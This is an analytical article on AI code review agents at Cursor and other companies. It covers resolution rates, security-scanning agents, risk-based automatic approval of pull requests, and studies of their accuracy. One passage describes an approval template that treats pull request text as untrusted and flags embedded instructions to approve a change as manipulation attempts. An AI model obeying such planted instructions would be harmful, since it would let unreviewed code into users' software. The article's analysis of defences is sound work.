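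Since April 2026, Bugbot has been able to turn a human reviewer's comment about a problem it missed into a candidate rule for that repository. It also draws on replies and downvotes, tests candidate rules on new pull requests, and switches off active rules that attract steady complaints. By Zhao's count, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and produced about 44,000 rules. Developers can edit or delete the rules, which matters if a team has been downvoting correct but inconvenient reports.

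### Autofix and the repairs nobody merges

Cursor took Autofix out of beta on 26 February 2026, a week before it released Automations. When Bugbot reports a bug, Autofix starts a cloud agent that writes and tests a fix. In the mode Cursor recommends, the agent pushes the fix to a new branch and posts a preview in the pull request. The author can then merge the fix with a short command.

According to Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix*, a team can instead let the agent push repairs straight to the pull request's branch, with no action from the author. The next chance to reject a bad repair then comes when someone reviews the whole pull request. This mode can also loop, because each repair pushed starts a new review, which may find another bug. Cursor therefore stops Autofix after three attempts per pull request. This limit probably explains a complaint in the forum thread *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid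 pr*, where Autofix stopped partway through a pull request with 20 bugs and the user had to start another agent by hand.

Kaplan reports that authors merge over 35% of Autofix's changes, but doesn't break down the nearly two-thirds that go unused. These probably include faulty repairs, repairs of bugs that didn't exist, and sound repairs that arrived after the author had already fixed the problem. An author who merges a preview with one command may also not have read it closely. The merge rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent gets a repair right. An unused repair on its own branch does no harm. Bugbot's comment stays on the pull request, and the author can write a different fix, dismiss the report or merge with the bug still in place.

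Autofix also makes the resolution rate harder to interpret. The measure compares a report with the merged code, so an agent's fix presumably counts the same as a developer's. If a team lets Autofix push directly, one agent can report a bug, another can change the code, and a model can record the bug as resolved before any person has judged whether it was real.

### What independent studies found

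Zhao compared Bugbot with five competitors on public repositories, using a language model to judge whether the merged code addressed each comment. Bugbot came first, almost 15 points ahead of second-place Greptile. But the tools had reviewed different pull requests, and teams that choose different tools may also handle comments differently.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reached a different ranking. It examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex from 341 popular Python repositories and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread resolved on GitHub. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied only CodeRabbit. It sorted developers' replies to CodeRabbit in 239 repositories into acceptance, further discussion and rejection.

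| Tool | Zhao: addressed in the merged code | Independent figure | What the independent study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% | Threads marked resolved |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% | Threads marked resolved |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% | Threads marked resolved |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | 36.4% | Replies that accepted the comment |

Cursor leads Copilot by 31 points in Zhao's count but trails it by almost six in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Different definitions must explain part of the gap. A developer can close a thread without changing the code, which would raise Copilot's figure in the study but not in Zhao's count. The tools also comment on different things. Functional defects, meaning code that does the wrong thing or lacks something it needs, made up 88% of Cursor's resolved comments but only 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more with documentation and alternative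 solutions. Zhao's measure is closer to what a team wants to know, but Zhao works for the company whose tool came first in it. The independent study supports the more modest claim that developers resolve about two-thirds of Cursor's comments, with or without changing the code.

Results for other tools vary just as widely. Cynthia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60 to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. Alenezi mentions a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which 73.8% of comments were resolved, while *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives an estimate near 40% for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines. The tools and definitions differ too much to rank the tools by these numbers.

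The independent studies are more useful on why developers reject comments. In the CodeRabbit study, developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered. False alarms were the most common reason, accounting for 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all answered comments. In another 23.7% of rejections, the developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose, for instance in a prototype. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments and found 67 in which the agent was wrong and 112 in which the developer had intended the code to be that way. In 114 others, the developer had accepted the advice but never closed the thread, which is further evidence against treating every unresolved comment as a false positive.

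Both samples leave out most comments because developers rarely reply. Lin and colleagues had replies to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments, and Cynthia and colleagues found replies to 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved ones. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and the samples miss those who fix a bug without replying, so the true share of false alarms could be well below 24%. It could also be higher if developers mostly ignore bad comments. CodeRabbit also improved during the study, with its acceptance rate rising by about half a percentage point a month over the two years of data ending in September 2025.

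Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model had an F1 score of 76%. F1 combines the share of rejected comments a model catches with the share of its rejection predictions that are correct. A vendor could use such a model to hide comments that developers seem likely to reject. Developers would have fewer false alarms to read and the resolution rate would probably rise, but some of the hidden comments would be about real bugs.

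## Four agents that look for security flaws

Bugbot was already commenting on Cursor's pull requests, sometimes about security, but by March 2026 the company's security team had also built four agents on Automations. Travis McPeak, Cursor's head of security, explains in *Securing our codebase with autonomous agents* that the team built them because pull requests had increased fivefold in nine months. The new agents were reviewing more than 3,000 a week. If a security engineer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours a week, the full working time of about twelve people. Security teams always have more work than they can manage, as McPeak said on a podcast that Fowler (2026) summarized in *Never trust your coding agent*, but few could hire enough engineers to review that many pull requests.

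Static analysis, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, still helped but was no longer enough. The security team couldn't adjust Bugbot's prompt to Cursor's threat model, the company's account of what attackers might want and how they might get it. The team also wanted a check that would block a merge for a security flaw but not for every lesser fault Bugbot reports.

### New changes and old code

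Suppose a developer at the online shop adds a page where customers download their invoices, and the web address of each invoice ends in the invoice number. If the code never checks whose invoice it is, any customer can change the number and read a stranger's name and address. The tests still pass because the developer wrote them for customers who open their own invoices.

The pull request starts Agentic Security Review. The agent follows the prompt in Cursor's *Find vulnerabilities* and traces each value an attacker could control to the point where it could do harm. Here it would trace the invoice number from the web address to the database query. It then looks for anything that already blocks the attack, such as a permission check elsewhere in the program. It reports a flaw only if it can describe a plausible attack, cite the code as evidence and rate the severity as medium or higher. It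 may comment on the pull request and post a summary in Slack, but it may not change any code.

This high bar reduces the number of comments, but it also means the agent misses some flaws. Two minor flaws can add up to a serious one, and an agent that judges them separately would report neither. On each run, the agent also rechecks its earlier findings, reports the valid ones again, and closes the old comment threads. If a run misses a flaw that the previous run found, the only warning about it is in a closed thread.

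Cursor's page for the template lists a schedule and new commits to the default branch as triggers. A commit on the default branch has usually merged already, so a team that copies the template and wants the review done before the merge has to choose a pull request trigger.

Vuln Hunter searches code that was merged long ago. It divides the repository into segments and looks for vulnerabilities in each. It runs once a day, according to daily.dev's *Cursor built a fleet of security agents to solve a familiar frustration*. The security team decides which findings are real and often asks a Cursor agent, from Slack, to write the fix, so a false alarm takes some of a specialist's time but doesn't lead to a code change. The agent may have more trouble finding a flaw that depends on code in two segments, such as an invoice page and the login system.

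### Vulnerable libraries and broken rules

Much of the shop's software comes from other people. If someone discovers a flaw in the library that turns invoices into PDF files, the shop has to install a corrected version and make sure nothing else breaks. McPeak writes that most security teams eventually give up on this work and pass it to the engineers, who leave it in a backlog. At Cursor, an agent called Anybump now does nearly all of this work.

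The prompt published in Cursor's *Remediate dependency vulnerabilities* is written for cases where a Linear issue describes the vulnerable library. The agent finds every place in the repository that calls the library and works out which parts of the program the flaw could affect. If the flaw is in image handling and the shop's invoices contain only text, it may not matter. If it does matter, the agent picks the lowest version of the library that fixes it, reads the release notes for incompatible changes and tests the affected code. It opens a pull request only if the upgrade is "clearly safe". Otherwise it posts a summary and leaves the decision to a person.

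The tests show whether an upgrade breaks the program, but they are a poor check on whether the new version is harmless. Axios' *Cursor taps new security partner in push to secure vibe coding* (2026) describes a wave of attacks in which hackers put malware into new versions of open-source libraries. If the malware left the PDF functions intact, the shop's tests would pass. In April 2026, Cursor announced that developers could turn on access to vetted libraries from the security company Chainguard, which makes infected versions less likely to reach their projects.

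After the merge, Cursor also uses a canary deployment, which releases new code to a small part of the system first so that Cursor can catch a bad upgrade before it reaches everyone. A team that copies only the prompt doesn't get this protection.

The fourth agent, Invariant Sentinel, checks every day that the code still obeys a list of rules. The shop might require that every page with customer data checks for a login, and that no log file contains a card number. The agent splits the repository into segments and starts subagents, or helper agents, to compare the code with the list. It then compares the result with its memories of earlier runs. If something has changed, it checks again, updates its memories and sends the security team a Slack report with the exact places in the code. It can also write and run small programs to test its conclusions.

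Comparing each day with the day before keeps the reports short. But if the agent wrongly records the invoice page as compliant in its first week, later runs may treat the fault as normal until a person or one of the other agents catches it.

### The server behind them

The agents produce many findings, and language models rarely describe the same problem in the same words. One agent might report that the invoice page lacks an ownership check, and another that customers can read other people's addresses. The security team therefore wrote an MCP server that the agents share. It uses a classifier based on Gemini Flash 2.5, a small Google model, to decide whether such reports describe the same problem.

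If the classifier fails to match two reports of the same fault, someone investigates it twice. Merging two separate faults on the invoice page into one finding is more dangerous, because the team may repair the first and consider both settled.

The server also stores the findings, so the team can track results over time and adjust when the agents start. It gives every Slack message the same format and handles requests to dismiss or postpone a finding. The server runs on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that starts a program only when something calls it. Cursor has published reference code for the server and manages its security tools through Terraform.

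### From a private channel to a blocked merge

At first, Agentic Security Review only sent its findings to a private Slack channel, where the security team could judge them without disturbing the developers. Once the team was confident that the agent was finding real problems, they let it comment on pull requests. Later, they required pull requests to pass the agent's check before merging.

A false alarm is more disruptive at each stage. In the private channel it takes a few minutes of a security engineer's time, in a comment it also distracts the author, and at the final stage it holds up the change until someone resolves it. It makes sense to collect evidence early, when mistakes do the least harm, but McPeak doesn't say how accurate the agent had to be before it moved to the next stage.

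The private channel was a good place to count false alarms because specialists read the findings there, but it could not show how many flaws the agent had missed. A team could estimate that number by planting known flaws in test changes, or by counting how many of Vuln Hunter's findings are in code that Agentic Security Review had recently passed. The second method would underestimate the number if the two agents tend to overlook the same flaws.

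McPeak reports that the security agents review more than 3,000 pull requests and catch more than 200 vulnerabilities each week, or about one for every 15 pull requests. The post doesn't include a false-alarm rate, a breakdown by severity or an estimate of missed flaws. Very different agents could produce the same 200 findings. One might find 190 of the 200 real flaws in a week's code and raise ten false alarms, while another might find 100 of 500 real flaws and raise 100 false alarms.

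The post's other figures are hard to reconcile with the weekly count. McPeak writes that over two months, Agentic Security Review ran on thousands of pull requests and kept hundreds of issues out of production. Two months at 200 findings a week would total more than 1,700. The weekly rate may have been recent or included findings from the other agents, or people may have rejected many of the findings.

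### Snyk's objections

On 17 March 2026, the security company Snyk responded to McPeak's post with a detailed reading of the prompts. Snyk sells tools that compete with these agents, but it is also a Cursor partner whose products work inside the editor. Sawers (2026), in *Cursor turns its internal security agents into reusable templates*, attributes the criticism to Randall Degges, a Snyk vice president.

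Snyk's *I Read Cursor's Security Agent Prompts, So You Don't Have To* (2026) mostly praises the engineering. It presents about 15 lines as the whole prompt of Agentic Security Review and concludes that current models can already recognize common attacks and need only a method. The prompt on Cursor's site is somewhat longer, with rules for reporting and rechecking, but it is still short. Snyk credits much of the result to the shared server and the triggers around it. It also calls the 200 weekly findings "real" vulnerabilities, though McPeak didn't use that word when giving the figure and nobody has backed it with data.

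Snyk mainly objects that "the agent cannot mark its own homework." A model can flag a safe database query as dangerous, or lose track of a large codebase and miss a real flaw. Snyk wants a deterministic scanner, which applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time, to check the model's findings. It expects the most false alarms from Vuln Hunter, which examines far more code at once than a reviewer of single changes.

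The objection is sound, but a scanner can only confirm the kinds of flaw it has rules for. The flaw in the shop's invoice page is a missing check, so there may be no dangerous pattern to match. Snyk itself says that models are better than rule-based tools at finding such logic flaws. A clean scan would prove little here, and a test that tries to fetch someone else's invoice would be better evidence. McPeak also doesn't say that Cursor dropped its scanners when it added the agents.

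Snyk supports its case with BaxBench, a benchmark on which even the best models produced incorrect or insecure solutions 62% of the time. That result is a reason to review AI-written code carefully, but BaxBench measures how well models write code, so it provides little evidence of how well they review it.

Snyk also objects to the timing of the checks, because by the time an agent comments on a pull request, the developer has moved on to other work and has to come back to it. Snyk would rather scan code in the editor as the AI model writes it, as its own product does. This would save time, but a check on the pull request also covers people who use another editor or have turned the scanner off. According to Cursor's *Security Agents*, developers can now also type `/review-security` to examine a change before they push it, though they have to remember to do so.

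The four agents don't meet some needs of large companies. Anybump can install a safer library, but it doesn't produce the inventory of components, the license checks or the audit trail that a regulated company may have to give its customers. Snyk concedes that producing these is a different kind of work and that a startup with one repository might need nothing beyond Anybump. Snyk also warns that templates and MCP servers can contain malicious code, a risk that grows with the access a team gives them.

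An incident later in the year supports Snyk's broader point that a security program has to cover more than code changes. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor, exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it. An attacker used the key to copy records of old agent sessions, found passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove from a few of them, and used those to enter some of Cursor's business tools. On 29 October 2026, the attacker placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it.

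No human or AI reviewing pull requests would have seen that a key had leaked at a supplier. Cursor's response included an automatic search for passwords and keys (secret scanning) across all its code repositories and some other internal data. This is closer to the fixed-rule scanning Snyk recommends than to writing a better prompt.

Snyk's example of a combined approach is Labelbox, which cleared a backlog of vulnerabilities several years old by running Cursor and Snyk together. Snyk gives no figures for how much each tool contributed.

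### From internal agents to products

Cursor released Security Review in beta for Teams and Enterprise customers on 30 April 2026. It consists of two ready-made agents that resemble Cursor's internal ones. Security Reviewer checks pull requests, and Vulnerability Scanner searches existing code on a schedule. Customers can add instructions and connect their own scanners through MCP.

Connecting a scanner only partly answers Snyk. If Security Reviewer chooses which of the scanner's results to report, the model can still omit a correct warning. The scanner provides an independent check only if people also see its results directly. Cursor moved further in this direction in November with a feature for publishing small web apps. According to Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), an app must pass both deterministic and agent-run security checks before it goes live, although an administrator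 can approve a blocked app.

On 23 September, Cursor released an updated Security Reviewer. Each finding now includes a severity, a description of the attack and a proposed fix. If someone dismisses a finding and gives a reason, the agent will not raise it again on that pull request. This spares authors repeated false alarms, but if someone hastily dismisses a correct warning, the flaw may go unnoticed until a later scan or an attacker finds it.

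The closest measure of accuracy in the release post is the share of comments developers accepted. A chart in Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* shows that share rising from 45–50% to 60–70%, while the average review time fell from 4.8 to 3.8 minutes. The post doesn't define acceptance, and as with Bugbot, developers may reject correct comments or accept wrong ones. Still, they did not accept 30–40% of comments even after the improvement, which is a good reason to try the agent in a private channel before letting it block merges.

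More findings also mean more repairs. In a workshop announcement, Cursor says the challenge for security teams is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. To address this, Cursor had added Vulnerability Remediation to the product by late October 2026. For each finding from Vulnerability Scanner, an agent writes a test that attempts the attack and runs it against the real code. In the shop's case, the test could log in as one customer and request another's invoice. If the request returns the invoice, the agent marks the finding as confirmed. It marks the finding as refuted if the tests show that the attack can't work, and as inconclusive if it can't reach a conclusion.

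For a confirmed finding, the agent opens a draft pull request with the tests, which fail until the flaw is fixed. Another agent then writes a fix, checks it against those tests and opens a second draft. Teams can switch the verification and repair stages on separately. Cursor never merges the fix, so a person decides whether to merge it. A team with a public repository should check who can see the first draft, because it shows how to exploit an unfixed flaw.

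These tests are Cursor's best answer to Snyk's complaint about AI checking its own work, because the program's response doesn't depend on the opinion of the agent that wrote the test. A successful attack in a realistic test is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the code is safe, since a different attempt might have succeeded. Cursor nevertheless puts refuted findings in a separate tab from "Needs you", which lists confirmed and inconclusive cases, so the team may not notice a wrongly refuted flaw unless someone looks there.

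Rollouts, which Cursor released on the same day as the updated Security Reviewer, watches for faults after a change is merged. It grew out of Change Monitors, a product of Firetiger, which Cursor bought. When a pull request opens, Rollouts reads the diff and posts a monitoring plan with the likely risks, the intended effect, the measurements it will check and any gaps in them. People can edit the plan. Each deployment of the change then triggers a check that compares those measurements with their earlier values. Rollouts reports separately on test servers and live servers, with a verdict of healthy, regression or inconclusive.

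If the shop adds the missing permission check, the plan might specify that refused requests for invoices should rise while successful downloads by the rightful customers stay steady. Rollouts could then treat the rise as intended and still detect whether the new check locked out rightful customers. When it detects a regression, it identifies the change it suspects and alerts the author. Depending on the settings, it can also pause a gradual release or open a pull request that reverses the change. Cursor states that Rollouts does not merge or roll back by itself, so a faulty version may stay live overnight until someone approves the reversal.

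Lalkaka writes that Rollouts can catch a fault in one region before a general alert would go off, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Rollouts is better suited to finding broken features than security holes. If the permission check were still missing, a thief downloading strangers' invoices one at a time would look much like an ordinary customer and cause no errors or delays for Rollouts to detect.

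According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026 but kept the underlying agent software.

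## Approving low-risk changes without a human reviewer

Bugbot and the security agents comment on pull requests and can hold them up, but many teams also require a colleague's approval before a change merges. The developer who corrected "1 items" at the online shop then has to wait for a colleague to review a two-line change. Cursor built another automation that can approve such changes. The company calls it agentic codeowners, after CODEOWNERS, a file that lists who is responsible for which parts of a repository.

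In *Agentic codeowners*, Zakariasson (2026) explains why Cursor wanted to approve low-risk changes without a human reviewer. A CODEOWNERS file assigns reviewers by file path, regardless of risk, so a safe reorganization of 50 files needs the same approval as a three-line change to critical code. Low-risk pull requests waited in queues, and high-risk ones got too little attention because reviewers had too many to read.

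The agentic codeowners automation starts when someone opens a pull request or pushes new commits to it. A model rates the risk, approves the safest changes and assigns up to two reviewers to each of the others. The author still merges the change, or GitHub does it automatically if the author has chosen that option. The model decides whether a colleague needs to read each change, whereas a team that uses only Bugbot can still have a colleague read them all.

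### Five levels of risk

Cursor has published the agent's instructions as a template, Cursor's *Assign PR reviewers*.

| Risk level | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Comments, documentation, tests, small wording changes, reversals of earlier changes | Approves |
| Low | A small feature behind an off switch; an update to one isolated endpoint (an address that programs call) | Approves unless ownership or correctness is unclear |
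| Medium | Shared libraries; login, billing or permission logic | Assigns up to two reviewers |
| Medium-high | Job queues, infrastructure settings, data models | Assigns experts in that area and never approves |
| High | The security model; database changes that affect live data; edits to CODEOWNERS | Assigns experts and never approves |

To choose a level, the agent considers which parts of the program the change touches, how complex it is, and how it could affect infrastructure, users and security. It also estimates the blast radius, or how much of the system a faulty change could damage. It ignores pure formatting. If the risk is unclear, it should lean toward asking for a review.

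The agent has to reach its rating from the code alone. Suppose a pull request titled "Fix typo on help page" also changes how the shop calculates discounts. The agent should disregard the title, find the discount change in the diff and ask for a reviewer. Under the template, everything in a pull request is untrusted input, meaning text from someone with no authority to instruct the agent. That includes the description, file names and code comments. If any of these contains an instruction to approve the change immediately, the agent should treat it as a possible attempt at manipulation.

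The agent picks reviewers who have contributed a lot to the affected code or worked on it recently, unless two reviewers are already assigned. It then posts a summary in Slack. At Cursor, Pertschuk and colleagues also have it record each decision in a Notion database, so that people can audit its work and adjust the instructions. The audit matters because authors will probably complain about waiting for an unnecessary review, but nobody complains when the agent approves a change too easily.

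Some of the examples are riskier than their level suggests. The template puts reversals at the lowest level, presumably because the old code has already been in use. But if the shop reverses the change that stopped customers from reading each other's invoices, the flaw returns. The original invoice page might also have passed as low risk. It was isolated, and because its flaw was a missing permission check, it contained no permission logic that would have moved it to the medium level.

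Cursor's blocking security check is a second barrier for such cases, so the agent is not allowed to assign anyone from the security team as a reviewer. If another team copies this rule without having such a check, a change to its login system could get no review from a security specialist.

### Three changes under these rules

A comment in the shop's code labels prices as euros, but the program stores them in cents. A developer corrects the comment. The program ignores comments when it runs, so the correction doesn't affect customers. If the diff contains nothing else, the agent rates the change as very low risk and approves it within minutes.

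Another developer wants to store a gift card number with each order. This takes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. Migrations that affect live data are normally high risk, but the template makes an exception for those that only add simple new tables, or columns that default to empty, false or zero. The new column is empty for all existing orders, so the agent approves the pull request.

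An hour later, the developer pushes a second commit that adds an index, which lets the database find orders by gift card number more quickly. Building an index on a large table can block new orders until it finishes, depending on the database and the method. The push starts another run. The exception no longer applies because the migration now does more than add a column. The agent has to withdraw its approval, explain why in a comment and assign reviewers, perhaps the people who wrote earlier migrations for the same table. But the first approval may still stand until that run finishes, so a developer who merges right after the push could add the index to the main branch under an approval that didn't cover it.

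In the last change, a support manager edits a text file called `returns.md` to extend the refund period from 30 days to 60. The shop's chatbot sends this file to a language model as part of its instructions, so the edit changes which refunds the chatbot promises. The template generally treats changes to such files as risky, so the agent should ask for a review even though the file looks like documentation, which is very low risk.

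To apply this rule, the agent has to search the repository for code that loads the file, because the file's name doesn't show what it is for. If the agent doesn't search, it may approve the edit as documentation, and the shop may not notice until refunds go up. The template also exempts trivial typo fixes, and adding a missing "not" can look like one even though it reverses the instruction.

### What the model is asked to do and what GitHub enforces

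All these rules are text given to a model, which usually follows them. The code host, which stores the repository and carries out merges, can enforce some rules regardless of the model's output. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists settings that block a merge until the pull request meets certain conditions.

One GitHub setting requires a code owner's approval for changes to any file that has an owner. The template also forbids the agent to approve a pull request that needs an owner's review, but if the model does so anyway, GitHub still blocks the merge until the owner approves. A company that wants a person to read every change to its payment code should therefore name an owner for that code and turn on this setting, which is stronger protection than the word "billing" in a prompt.

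Another setting cancels existing approvals when new commits change the diff. It prevents the problem in the gift card example, because the developer can't merge the index until a person or the agent approves the new version. Waiting for a human to approve again can take hours after every small correction, but an agent is much faster, so teams that automate approval have less reason to leave the setting off.

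GitHub's rules depend on accounts, file paths and the number of approvals, so they apply equally to a corrected comment and a changed discount in the same file. By default, administrators can bypass them. Cursor also allows exceptions for urgent changes or when the agent has picked the wrong reviewers. According to Zakariasson, an engineer can use a Slack command to merge outside the normal process but must give a short reason, which the company uses for audits and to improve the system.

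GitHub also prevents an account from approving a pull request it opened. In the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user complained that the approval agent couldn't approve small documentation updates from other automations because they all acted as `cursor[bot]`. A Cursor employee suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account, so that the pull requests would appear under the user's name and the agent could approve them from a different account. One agent would still write the change and another would approve it, so satisfying GitHub's rule wouldn't guarantee an independent review.

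GitHub is stricter about pull requests from its own agent. If a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. But according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count if an administrator allows it. The administrator can also limit which file paths Copilot may approve, and new commits cancel its approval. These limits are settings, so they don't depend on how a model interprets a prompt.

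### PR Routing & Approval

Cursor has since turned the template into a managed product called PR Routing & Approval. The copy of Cursor's documentation that Tech Dev Notes saved in June 2026 uses an earlier name, Approval Agents. The product works with GitHub and with Origin, a code host that Cursor introduced in *Origin Code Hosting*.

According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, a team can set the highest risk level that the agent may approve. It can also have the agent consider findings from Bugbot and the security agents. The agent then waits about eight minutes for their checks, which should usually be enough given their average review times. It doesn't approve the pull request if either reports a problem that needs human review or if a check is still running after the wait.

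If a check never started or skipped the latest commit, the approval agent decides without its findings. Suppose the shop has set Bugbot to review each pull request only once. Bugbot finds nothing wrong with the new gift card column, the developer then pushes the index, and the approval agent judges the new version without a Bugbot review of it. A team that relies on these findings should have the other agents review every push.

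Teams can write their own rules in files named `APPROVAL_POLICY.md`. Each file's rules apply to its folder and everything below it. In the shop's repository, a policy in the `checkout` folder could require a person to review any price change, while one in the `help` folder could let the agent approve new wording. If two policies conflict, the agent follows the one closest to the changed file. If it isn't clear which is more specific, the agent follows the stricter one.

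These policies override the general risk threshold, so anyone who can edit them can loosen the whole system. If a pull request changes a policy, Cursor's agent judges it by the old version, so the pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. Once the new version has merged, though, it applies to the next pull request. The shop should therefore put the policy files under required owner review, so that GitHub blocks every change to them until a person approves it.

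On GitHub, the agent now requests reviews only from people who are listed in CODEOWNERS for a changed file, have recently worked on a changed file, or are named in the team's instructions. If nobody qualifies, the author has to find a reviewer.

By default, the agent's check on GitHub shows success even when the agent finishes a run without approving the pull request. If a team requires this check for merging but doesn't separately require an approval, the check won't block unapproved pull requests unless the team turns on "Fail Check When Not Approved".

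In June, only administrators could edit the agent. Now all members on Team plans can edit it, but Enterprise plans still limit editing to administrators. Cursor's setup guide for the original template, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, recommends starting with one repository, branch or label and expanding once the team trusts the results. According to Releasebot, teams can also write their own approval agent, starting from a template in the Agent SDK.

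### Framer asks whether anyone wants the change

Framer, which makes a tool for building websites, adopted the original template soon after Cursor released Automations. The developer who proposed it describes the experience in *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer*. In early tests, the agent sometimes approved a pull request, withdrew the approval and then approved it again. Framer changed the prompt so that the agent must write down its evidence before approving. The agent must address whether the change could fail silently, whether anyone would notice, and whether the change has effects that aren't obvious. If any answer is weak, the agent raises the risk by one level.

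Framer also saw that a change can be correct and still not be what the team wants, which no one can tell from the code alone. If a developer at the shop moves the "Buy" button to the other side of the page, the code may be correct, but the designers may have put the button where it was for a reason. Framer therefore requires a Slack conversation for a low-risk change, in which someone other than the author agrees to the approach. The author links to the conversation in the pull request, and the agent checks that someone has agreed and that the change roughly matches what they discussed. According to the Framer developer, this is still faster than a code review.

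The agreement rule also depends on the model, because the agent could misread the conversation. Framer added a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model: when an automatically approved change merges, a separate program notifies the team in Slack, and the agent can't prevent the message. Anyone who objects can still ask for changes, but the code is already in the main branch by then.

Framer's chief technology officer accepted the risk for a one-month trial. Staff monitored the approved changes during the trial and found none that a person would have firmly rejected. This is encouraging, but the standard is lenient, since reviewers often ask for improvements to changes they wouldn't reject.

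Over 30 days, the agent approved 155 pull requests in one repository. A run cost about $0.14, but the cost per approved pull request was around $9. If both figures are right, the agent ran about 64 times for each approval, or nearly 10,000 times in the month. That is possible because it runs again on every push and also rates changes it doesn't approve. A team that budgets $0.14 per approval would spend far more than it planned.

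Developers at Framer soon adapted their work to the agent. When a change involves moving a lot of code, one developer puts the moves into a separate pull request, which the agent approves, so the human reviewer sees only the new behavior. This makes review easier, but the same technique could split a risky change into parts that each look safe, since the template has the agent rate one pull request at a time.

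The developer who wrote the account uses another company's coding agent, Devin, to fix trivial bugs while on call. The approval agent then approves the fix, and the process takes a few minutes without involving a second person. The quality of the human check then depends on how closely the developer reads the fix.

### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, built its own system for approving low-risk changes to one of its oldest and largest repositories. The repository contains the company's marketing site, sign-up process and customer dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. These used to wait an average of 29 hours before merging, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). Reviewers approved more than half of them without commenting and 18% in under five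 minutes.

In Vercel's system, a Gemini model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and rates it as high or low risk. The model must quote lines from the diff before giving its rating. The system approves low-risk pull requests automatically and requires human review for high-risk ones. Some rules don't involve the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high risk, files with protected owners always need human review, and first-time contributors never get automatic approval.

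Unlike Cursor's agent, the model has no tools. It can't run commands or open other files, so even if someone manipulates it, the worst outcome is one wrong approval. But it also can't check how the rest of the program uses a file. Given the edit to `returns.md`, it would have to guess from the text whether a chatbot reads the file. It rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, whereas Cursor's agent should ask for a review when in doubt.

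Vercel tuned the model to err toward rating changes as high risk, and it gives that rating to 92% of security changes. The other 8% could merge without a reviewer.

The company introduced the system in stages. At first, the ratings had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Engineers then saw each rating with its reasons and could mark it as incorrect. The approvals began to count only after that. Vercel had decided in advance when it would stop the experiment, for example if the share of changes that engineers had to revert (undo) rose above three times the usual 1.7%.

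Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours.

With no reverts in 671 cases, the true revert rate is probably below 0.6%, which is good evidence that these changes were safe. It is weaker evidence that review would have made no difference, because Vercel didn't choose at random which changes got a review, and authors may have asked for one when they felt less sure of their work. The count also excludes faults that someone fixed with a new change instead of a revert.

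Deployment rollbacks, in which a team returns the live site to an earlier version, fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. No automatically approved change led to a rollback during the experiment. One rollback followed an incident caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had rated that change as high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

The 58% in the title doesn't quite fit the other figures. People voluntarily reviewed 43% of the low-risk pull requests, so at most 57% of all pull requests could have skipped review, even if every one had been low risk. The 58% may come from a later period.

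Reviewers had just over five changes a week to read instead of 13. For large high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 to 9 hours. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, but the share of high-risk changes that people approved hastily fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

Meta has done the same on a far larger scale with a system called RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. A large difference is expected, since RADAR looks for low-risk changes. The figures don't show how human reviewers would have done with the same changes.

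RADAR's gradual approach to automatic approval would also suit smaller companies. Meta's main AI tool for routine code changes gets automatic approval for a type of task only after 60 days without an incident and with few reverts or human rejections. Even then, the number of merges a day is limited, and each change waits for a set time so that a person can reject it. Cursor's template allows automatic approval from the first day.

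### What human review is for

Reverts and incidents measure only whether faulty code got through. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge of the code, introduces new colleagues to it, keeps the team aware of what is changing and gives the organization some control. An agent's approval serves none of these purposes except perhaps the last.

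Merging a single low-risk change without a human reviewer loses little knowledge, since nobody else needs to know about a corrected comment. The loss adds up when more than half of all changes merge this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was reluctant to automate it fully for that reason.

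Risk-based approval may also concentrate knowledge in fewer people. New developers could learn to review on easy changes, but these no longer need a reviewer. The agent picks reviewers from the edit history, so difficult changes go to the people who already know the code best. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off at Meta favorable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review. They expect that this could change as RADAR handles more changes.

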